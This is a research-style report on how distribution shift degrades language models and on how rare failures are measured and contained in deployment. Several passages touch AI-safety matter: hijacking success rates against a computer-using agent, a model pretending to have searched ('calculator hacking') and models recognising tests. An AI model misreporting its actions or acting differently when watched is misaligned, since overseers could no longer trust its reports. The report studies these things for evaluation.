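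The effect of time looks small. The model with newer data won about 54% of comparisons, excluding ties. The two training sets overlapped because each contained everything up to a certain month, whereas the training sets for user groups and places did not overlap.

The results for groups and places are very lopsided, and ordinary differences between people may not be the only cause. By one of the study's measures, requests differed less between user groups than between periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. Heavy users often sent many requests built from one template, so the training data for a rival trained on the same group may have included near copies of the test requests. Language may explain some of the difference between places, since one of the study's examples from Paris is in French.

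LENS gives a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' messages good reason to collect fresh data before opening in a new market. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, the most capable ones available. Each of the 81 models was a base model that learned to follow instructions from a few thousand examples, all from a narrow group of users. A frontier model's training covers far more kinds of user, so it may already include people like the customers in Tokyo.

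### From exam cases to lay users

Medical exam questions describe patients more concisely and helpfully than patients describe themselves, and a University of Oxford experiment shows how much this can matter. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the United Kingdom acted out medical scenarios. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what kind of care to seek, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

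| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes this largely to users' difficulty providing the necessary context. In some conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the user left it out of the final answer.

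Only part of this is a lack of robustness in the model. If a user never mentions a stiff neck, the right diagnosis may be impossible to find from the message alone. But a doctor would ask about it, and a model that can ask but doesn't has failed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's vague or misframed worry and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap". It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects unsafe plans, since accuracy on ready-made cases doesn't measure either.

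Based on the table, perfect robustness to lay users could raise success at naming conditions from about a third to 95%, but success at choosing the right care only to 56%. That is too low for anyone to rely on, so the larger obstacle to choosing care was the models' low accuracy even without lay users. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on both tasks.

Medical benchmarks also rarely include the clinical data that patients bring. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, classified 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, and raw clinical material in only 0.6%. They also point out that consumers, unlike clinicians, lack the knowledge to evaluate an answer critically. Consumers are therefore likely to miss mistakes that could do serious harm.

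*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real threads of patients' questions. An automatic judge gave GPT-5's answers an average of 75.2 out of 100 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. Claude Haiku lost 25 points by the second follow-up. Later questions may be harder, so these figures don't isolate the effect of having a conversation. Other researchers have isolated that effect by keeping the task the same.

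### Tasks spread over several messages

People rarely state everything they want in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

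The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. On average, the models lost 39% of their single-message score when the instruction was split across messages, and two messages were enough to cause a drop. When the same pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of that score, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Missing information also explains little, because the user had normally supplied every piece by the end.

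This is a paired test, which nobody has yet run on freelance projects. The loss is far larger than the loss from rewording a question. Laban and colleagues ran every version ten times. When the task came in pieces, a model's performance in its better runs, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. With randomness turned down as far as possible, GPT-4o's gap was 2.8 points when it received the whole task at once and about 30 points when the task came in pieces, even with the simulated user's randomness turned down too. The shift produced this inconsistency, so these failures should count as results of distribution shift.

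#### Whether newer models still get lost

Several groups have repeated the experiment with variations. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the pieces in a more natural order. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who also correct earlier details and move from one task to a related one. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks and graded only the last answer.

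| Study | Model | Task | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Average of four kinds | 91.1% | 48.5% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | School maths | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Repairing software | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | School maths | 95.1% | 65.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Database queries | 94.4% | 42.1% |
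| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | School maths | 95.1% | 76.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Programming | 96.0% | 93.0% |

(Liu and colleagues print 92.7% as GPT-5.2's single-message average, but their four task scores average 91.1%.)

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2025. Chen and colleagues found an average loss of 36 points across their eight models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller losses, ranging from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest single-message score of the study's five models but not the smallest loss, so a better average did not guarantee better behaviour in conversation.

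Programming is an encouraging exception. GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its programming score in the test by Liu and colleagues, while Luna lost three points in the later test. The studies used different methods, so progress doesn't explain the whole difference, but Chen and colleagues suspect that developers' recent work on coding assistants has also helped, which would fit Karpathy's account of uneven training.

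Some of the worst results reflect the test more than the effect of conversation. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero on the software repairs in the study by Tack and colleagues, but at least some of these agents had used up their limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly by searching files. GPT-5.5's six-point drop amounts to only three of the 50 repair tasks. *ToolTurns* (2026) found a drop of 6.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 between opening requests and second follow-ups, but its automatic judge could not see some evidence from earlier in the dialogue, which may have distorted the scores.

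None of the four retests of divided tasks includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Unlike real users, the simulated users never point out that an answer looks wrong, which makes the test harder than real use. They also nearly always supply everything the model needs, which makes it easier.

#### Why it happens and what helps

Laban and colleagues trace much of the loss to models that answer too early. A model fills the gaps in an incomplete request with assumptions, offers a full solution, and then keeps parts of it when the user supplies the real details. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and asking again for the final answer. On tasks with a definite right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the overall success rate from 69% to 75%. Some of those outcomes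 would probably have changed on a rerun with the original replies left in place, but the net gain suggests that a model's own earlier replies cause part of the loss.

Models also confuse what a user has mentioned with what the user wants. In one problem from Chen and colleagues, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests changing Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then withdraws the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, instead of $6. Across the eight models, suggesting and then withdrawing a change like this lowered accuracy by a further eight points. A user could easily miss this kind of error because the wrong answer looks plausible.

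Researchers disagree about how to close the gap. Liu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor better training can do it, because users leave out information and the model has to guess what a typical person would mean. But when they had a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear request, guided by rules learned from a few examples, they recovered more than half of the loss for all three models they tested. Most of the necessary information must therefore have been in the conversation, which makes their argument hard to accept.

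Training also works, at least for small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait for missing details, and then to answer a task split across messages as if it had arrived in one. This closed 75–100% of the gap on school maths. An organisation that can't retrain its model can repeat the user's requirements before the final answer. In Laban and colleagues' tests, that raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when one message contained the whole task.

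### Languages and dialects

Developers write and test most benchmarks in English. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same 11,829 exam questions in 29 languages, so the scores are directly comparable. The 36 models tested did well in widely written languages and markedly worse in those with little text online, with gaps of up to 24.3%. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) automatically rewrote six English benchmarks in 38 varieties of English, including dialects and the English of second-language speakers. Accuracy across seven models fell by up to 46.3%.

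Both figures are the worst results from many comparisons, so the typical loss is smaller. Automatic rewriting can also change a question's meaning or produce sentences that no speaker of the dialect would write. The studies predate the leading models of late 2026, but they are still good evidence that a model's average accuracy in English can be a poor guide to its accuracy for other users.

This shift can be rare overall and still affect every request from some users. If 1% of a company's users write in Yoruba, a 20-point loss of accuracy in that language lowers the company's overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The company may be slow to notice, because staff who don't read Yoruba can't check the answers, and customers who get poor ones may simply leave.

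The remedy is often to collect data and test with speakers of the language. If an organisation stays out of a market because its model works badly in the local language, poor robustness to that shift limits deployment there, even if it doesn't affect deployment elsewhere.

### New facts and rarely recorded ones

Training cannot give a model information about events that happen after the training ends. If the model also cannot look things up, a wrong answer about last week's election is not a failure of robustness as defined here, because the model had no means of finding the right one. Answering confidently, rather than responding that the information is unavailable, is still a serious fault.

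A similar limit applies to older facts that few people have written about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives it from a statistical idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, then about 20% of further birthdays drawn from the same source should be ones that never appeared in the data. A birthday follows no rule, so the model can only guess at those. The paper concludes that a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can't supply the missing birthdays, but it can teach the model to decline to answer.

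OpenAI's announcement of that paper, from September 2025, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short questions with mostly obscure answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model has higher average accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Anyone who chose on accuracy alone would pick the more harmful model. Few users could spot the errors, because people mostly ask such questions when they don't know the answer.

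Search can help with both kinds of fact if a reliable page exists, but the model still has to read that page correctly, and some models do worse when a text has changed since their training. Seegmiller and Preum cite a 2025 study by Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro in which reading comprehension fell by as much as 70% as passages diverged from the versions in pretraining data. This is a lack of robustness, because the answer is on the page. Search doesn't eliminate the problem with conversations either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that looking up documents improved answers, but that GPT-5.6 Luna still lost an average of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale when the question came in pieces.

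### Inputs chosen by an attacker

All the shifts so far come from people who want the model to succeed. An attacker looks for inputs on which it fails, so the share of inputs that cause failure hardly matters. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and the attacker can find one of the rest, the attack works. Averages over ordinary traffic therefore don't measure this risk. A useful measure has to specify the attacker's skill and number of attempts.

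Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, reports how often an automated attacker hijacked the model while it operated a computer through the screen. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted programming environment, no attack succeeded.

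If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 40. Since the model resisted all 200 attempts in about a fifth of the scenarios, it must have been much harder to hijack in some than in others. There may have been few scenarios, since 57.1% and 78.6% match 8 and 11 out of 14. The contrast between the two environments matters more than the exact rates, because it suggests that an organisation can reduce the danger by limiting what an agent can see and do, even if the model stays the same. Newer models may also resist better.

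In those tests an outsider attacks a user's agent, whereas in misuse the user is the attacker and wants help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. Developers therefore run filters that screen requests and answers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

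That is close to a relaxation test with a published result. Better filters would lead to wider release, while a higher average score would not. It is also the clearest case of a lack of robustness holding back the most capable models, although here the filter must be robust, against people trying to get past it. The pause covers one company's new models, and its existing ones remain available.

A stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests, as may have happened with Golikov and colleagues' scrambled maths problems, so strictness alone isn't enough. Filters also have to get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and unusual but harmless requests are the hardest to classify.

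### Ranking the shifts

The order below is for a general assistant that answers ordinary users without supervision. Conversation ranks first because it affects so many uses and still causes large losses in 2026 models. The move to lay users can cause even larger losses, but it ranks second because the best evidence comes from one field and from old models. Professional work would rank higher if shift caused its whole shortfall, but harder and vaguer tasks probably explain much of it. Rewording is very common but ranks last because leading models lose so little from it. Attacks are unranked because their frequency depends on what attackers stand to gain.

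The order would be different for other uses. For a bank's internal agent that receives requests as complete forms, conversation would matter little and changes in data formats would matter more. For a public health service in a multilingual country, language might matter most.

In the table, (m) marks a measured entry and (j) one based on judgement. Drops are in percentage points unless otherwise noted. They come from different models and tasks, so small differences between rows mean nothing.

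| Rank | Kind of shift | How often it occurs | How far performance drops | Chance of going unnoticed | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task spread over several messages | Very often (j) | 14–43 on average for 2026 retests of GPT models (m) | Medium to high (j) | Varies with the task (j) |
| 2 | Exam cases to lay users | Very often in consumer health (j) | At least 60 for naming a condition, 12 for choosing care; 2024 models (m) | High (j) | High (j) |
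| 3 | Tests to professional work | In most delegated work (j) | 28–47 below what test results predict, partly from lack of skill (j) | Medium (j) | Medium to high (j) |
| 4 | New or rarely recorded facts | Often (j) | 26–75% of answers wrong on obscure questions; 2025 models (m) | High (j) | Varies with the question (j) |
| 5 | Less common languages and dialects | Seldom overall, always for their speakers (j) | Up to 24% for languages and 46% for dialects (m) | High for the developer (j) | Medium to high (j) |
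| 6 | New users, places and months | Constantly (j) | Small models lose 44–88% of comparisons; fall in accuracy unknown (m) | High, but many answers may still be adequate (j) | Low (j) |
| 7 | Tool faults and changed formats | Now and then (j) | 0–6 for GPT-5.5 (m) | Medium (j) | Medium (j) |
| 8 | Reworded or lightly edited questions | Very often (j) | 0–3 for leading models (j) | Medium (j) | Low to medium (j) |
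| None | Inputs chosen by an attacker | Depends on the attacker's motive (j) | 17.8% of single attempts succeed, and 78.6% of scenarios fall within 200 attempts; Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer screen, no safeguards (m) | High, because attackers hide (j) | High (j) |

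## Whether rare failures can be measured before release

Many entries in that ranking are based on judgement, and failures that happen once in a thousand or a million uses are the hardest to measure. If such failures decide whether a model can work alone, someone has to estimate their frequency before release.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a bank tests a model on n independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the bank can rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

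upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table assumes that a person needs ten minutes to check each case.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 500 million hours |

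A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need about 470 cases to show a failure rate below 1%. Estimates of 99% time horizons are so uncertain partly because of the same arithmetic.

The bound also assumes that the cases are independent, but test cases often come in families. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the bank's 300 cases are 12 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 88 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about pages from one bank statement or invoices from one supplier.

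Kaur argues that the value of a safety benchmark depends on how rare the failure is, though some critics consider such benchmarks close to worthless. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to detect a model that complies 1% of the time, since that model would refuse all 520 in only about 0.5% of tests. A model that complies 0.1% of the time would refuse them all in 59% of tests.

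### Traffic that the test never sampled

The rule of three applies only to the distribution that supplied the test cases. Suppose 2% of the bank's real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the model might fail on all of them. The bound on the overall failure rate is then

0.98 × 3/n + 0.02.

With 300 clean cases the bound is 2.98%, with 30,000 it is 2.01%, and with any larger number it is still above 2%.

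Before release, the bank may have no real requests to sample, and nobody may have thought of the kind of request missing from its tests. If the bank knew which kind was missing, it could test another 300 cases of that kind. If none failed, the most that kind could add to the overall failure rate would fall from two percentage points to 0.02. A random sample of real requests would also include some, about six in every 300.

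More elaborate guarantees usually make the same assumption. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to choose a chatbot's instructions by bounding how bad its worst replies, rather than its average reply, will be. The basic bounds require test data from the distribution that the chatbot will meet in use, though the paper extends some of them to certain shifts.

Publicly available safety benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real chatbot requests, using a measure of similarity in wording. Requests within the same benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18, compared with 0.057 between benchmark requests and real ones. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

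### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can test its next model on users' conversations with the current one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is used to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

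When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its estimates of the actual rates were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2.

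Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. This is evidence that ordinary chat traffic changes slowly enough for recent conversations to represent future ones. The evidence doesn't cover a model with major new abilities, which may attract requests that nobody has made before.

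A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, which creates a shift between testing and deployment. Replaying conversations also reduces this shift. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Even a very large replay of conversations can miss a rare failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

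### Forecasting the worst outputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that never appear in the test. Their method uses the random variation in a model's replies to the same request. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000, a tester who tries it once will probably see a refusal. By sampling many replies, or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful reply, the tester can detect the 0.1% failure rate.

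The forecast then has three steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test request and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how many requests it takes, on average, to find one that high.
3. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. In the illustration below, −ln p falls by a quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

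| Number of requests | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

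The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny because these tests counted only one exact harmful sentence per substance. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and looked for useful instructions, the average error was about 1.5-fold.

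Sampling enough replies to measure a rare failure takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often. They then weight each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This estimates the original model's failure rate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models don't have.

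Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when they don't. Results from Angell and colleagues suggest that a forecast based on requests in one style could be far too low for users who write in another. They had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. Phi-4, a small open-weight model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to one request, but a 19% chance for the most dangerous of that request's 25 rewordings. Rewording lowers the average scores of leading models by only zero to three points, but a change like this one would barely affect an average, even though it could determine whether a model is safe to release.

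### Prediction sets for a new domain

With conformal prediction, a model gives several answers when it is unsure. For a multiple-choice question, it returns a set of options that should include the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The organisation runs the model on calibration questions with known answers. For each question, it records one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, then finds the cut-off below which about 90% of these scores fall. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set for a new question includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, if the new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

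An organisation could let the model act when the set contains only one option and refer other cases to a person. But the 90% is an average over all questions. If half of the sets contain a single option and include the right answer 80% of the time, while the larger sets always include it, the average is still 90%.

A cut-off from law questions may be too low for chemistry questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with unlabelled questions from the new domain. The method converts every question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a classifier to tell the two domains apart. Calibration questions that look more like the new domain then count for more in setting the cut-off. The method also adds an imaginary calibration question with an infinitely bad score and the same weight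 as the most heavily weighted real one. This addition makes the sets larger.

If only a few calibration questions resemble the new domain, the sets become very large. The effective number of calibration questions is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With fewer than nine calibration examples, the formulas imply that a 90% prediction set must include every option. Such a set doesn't narrow down the answer, but it is a useful warning that there is too little calibration data to do so at that confidence level.

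Zhexiao Lin and colleagues tried the method on 16 open-weight models, calibrating on one of 17 exam subjects and testing on another, covering all 272 pairings. Without the correction, every model fell well below 90% on some pairings, and several did so on more than half. The correction raised the median for every model and made the sets only modestly larger, though some pairings remained below 90%.

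The formal guarantee under shift is 90% minus a term that measures how much the model's scores differ between the two domains. Nobody can calculate that term without correct answers from the new domain. If the model is confidently wrong more often on chemistry questions that resemble the law questions, nobody can detect this from the weights. A bank would want much more than 90%. A guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 calibration questions even without shift, so the method still needs large samples.

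### Allowing for differences nobody measured

Reweighting corrected the customer-service average at the start because the company knew which requests were disputes. It can't correct for a difference that doesn't appear in the data, such as what the writer intended. Victoria Lin and colleagues therefore calculate how much worse such hidden differences could make the result:

worst-case error = reweighted error + S × σ × ν.

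Here σ measures how much of the variation in the model's errors the visible features don't predict, and ν measures how unevenly the test cases have to be weighted, with 1 meaning that the two sources look identical. S measures the strength of the hidden factors and is large when they explain both the model's errors and the difference between the sources.

Suppose the reweighted error is 10%, σ is 0.3 and ν is 1.2. The worst-case error is then 13.6% if S is 0.1, and 28% if S is 0.5. An evaluator can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to choose S. Victoria Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a known feature, measuring the effect, and using the result to guide that choice. A real hidden factor could still be stronger than that feature.

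They tested the approach with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics, using the original problems as the source and altered versions as the target. Ordinary reweighting gave estimates that were too optimistic for both kinds of alteration, especially when the change affected the reasoning a problem required. A large enough S closed the gap, but the researchers could find the right value only because they already had the answers to the altered problems. Most of the simpler text representations they tried showed almost no difference between the original problems and the harder versions, so an evaluator who relied on them would have had little reason to expect a shift.

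An evaluator also cannot safely reuse a value of S from another application. When the researchers trained models to do well in the worst case, the most helpful value of S was about 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech.

Like ordinary reweighting, the method requires the two sources to overlap, so this bound doesn't cover the 2% of requests that the bank's test could never have sampled either.

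### Whether lack of proof can hold back a robust model

Suppose a bank requires a failure rate below 0.01% but can check only 3,000 cases. Even a perfect model would not qualify, because finding no failures in those cases would establish only that the rate is below 0.1%. The lack of proof would then prevent deployment, even if the model were made more robust.

With a less strict limit, a good model can still fail to qualify by bad luck. If the bank requires 300 cases without a failure to show a rate below 1%, a model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The 0.5% model's chance rises to about 79% if the bank checks 2,000 cases and allows up to 12 failures. A bank with records of past payments could check that many, so at this level the obstacle is mostly effort. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language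 models* (2026) proposes a similar rule for particular groups of users. In its customer-support example, the limit on serious failures is 2.5%, and a model with an estimated rate of 1.8% doesn't qualify because the upper bound is 2.9%.

Aviation has a much stricter standard. Regulators in the United States and Europe expect failures that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers conventionally take to mean about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and the independence of backup systems. They document how they specified, wrote and checked the software, but don't claim to have measured its failure rate.

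Nobody can yet assess a language model by testing its parts separately, because its behaviour can't be predicted from those tests. For some conventional software, proof can replace testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that if engineers prove a program correct on all but a billionth of its expected inputs, they need no further tests to show that it meets a one-in-a-billion limit on failures. A bank could more easily prove that the software around a model works correctly, such as code that enforces a fixed limit on payments, than prove the same of the model itself.

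Medicine is a more realistic comparison for most uses. Kaur recounts that early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led to trials with planned sample sizes. A trial of 1,500 patients with no serious reactions rules out only rates above about one in 500. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who recommend reporting such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred. Regulators of drugs and medical devices can accept the remaining uncertainty if the expected benefit is large enough, and they keep collecting reports of harm after approval.

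No current language model could meet aviation's standard for work in which a failure would be catastrophic, however robust it was. A robust model could meet medicine's standard for many uses if its testers sampled the right users and requests. But a drug stays the same after its trial, while a language model can change, and Pan and colleagues want organisations to repeat the affected tests whenever they change a model, its instructions or its tools. One person spending ten minutes on each case would need more than two years to check 30,000 cases, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

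Developers could supply some of the missing proof with almost no effort. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of tests. Without both numbers, a customer or regulator can't calculate even the simplest upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs.

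## How organisations deploy models that are not robust, and what holds them back

Few organisations have the 30,000 checked cases they would need to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but many use language models anyway. They combine the model with people and ordinary software, so that the whole system can meet a standard that the model alone does not. If these additions are cheap and still work under distribution shift, organisations can widely deploy a model that is not robust. If they are expensive, a lack of robustness can limit even organisations that already use a model, because they could use a more robust one for more tasks.

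### Human review

A reviewer can catch any failure that a person would recognise, including kinds that nobody predicted. The main cost is the reviewer's time. Suppose a task takes a person h minutes, checking the model's version takes r minutes, and the person redoes the share e that the model gets wrong. Review then saves time when

r + e × h < h, or e < 1 − r/h.

If a 30-minute task takes five minutes to check, the model saves time unless it fails more than 83% of the time. If checking takes 25 minutes, the model saves time only if it fails less than 17% of the time.

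The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, but distribution shift can make both the model and the reviewer more likely to make mistakes. Suppose a model fails on 2% of ordinary insurance claims and a clerk catches nine in ten of those failures, so that 0.2% of claims go out wrong. The insurer then introduces a new kind of policy that is unfamiliar to both the model and the clerk. If the model fails on 20% of claims under this policy and the clerk catches only half of those failures, 10% go out wrong. Reviewers can also come to trust a model too much after a long run of correct output, and check its work less carefully. Rong Pan and colleagues, who apply reliability engineering to AI, list this excessive trust, known as automation bias, among the human causes of failure.

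Reviewing every action is also hard when an agent works quickly. If each check took 30 seconds, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would need 100 minutes of checking for every hour of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that they decide at set points, depending on how risky and reversible the next action is, and that they relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable. But an agent may prove reliable on ordinary cases and be given more freedom shortly before the cases change.

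### Narrow scope and hard limits

An organisation can also limit a model to work that it has good evidence the model can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in regular or pilot use, and 16 had fixed the sequence of steps in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It can choose how to carry out each step but not which step comes next.

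Giving an agent a narrow scope prevents failures on work it never receives, but people still have to do that work. This approach depends on recognising which requests are out of scope, and a distribution shift can cause some to be missed. Suppose 10% of requests are out of scope and a filter recognises 80% of them. The rest, 2% of all requests, still reach the agent. If it fails on half of those, these failures alone amount to 1% of all requests, the most that a business requiring 99% accuracy can accept.

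Rigid scripts can also cause failures. Nick Ung of the taxi company Lyft warns that overly scripted agents can't handle situations their developers didn't foresee (Lorica, 2026, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*). Lyft sends sensitive matters such as fraud and safety to people, but does not prescribe every step an agent takes.

Hard limits are rules that ordinary software enforces, whatever the model decides. One team that Melissa Pan and colleagues interviewed lets its agent investigate faults in live systems and write reports for engineers, but not change anything. An agent whose account has no permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever input it receives. Limits can also make a less accurate model acceptable. If the bank in the earlier payment example capped unattended payments so that it could lose at most 90 on each instead of 990, its accuracy threshold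 would fall from 99% to 90%, but staff would have to handle every payment above the cap.

Of all these measures, hard limits depend least on the model. Rong Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority like that of an "untrusted service account". Limits don't catch mistakes within the permitted range, such as a small refund to the wrong customer. They can also become outdated. If a shop caps cash refunds and later lets its agent issue store credit, the old cap won't cover the credit.

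### Automatic checks

Developers can quickly check code by running it and writing tests of what it does. According to Melissa Pan and colleagues, coding agents are rare in having such a check, and most other agents have no fast, automatic way to check their work. The team with the insurance agent learns of some mistakes only after they cause financial losses or delay a patient's approval.

Where no such test exists, a second model can judge the first one's output. If the first model is wrong 5% of the time and an independent judge misses a fifth of the errors, 1% of all outputs are undetected errors. A judge that is a copy of the first model may share its flaws and so miss more. If it misses four fifths of the errors, the figure rises to 4%. Every team in the interviews that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the output.

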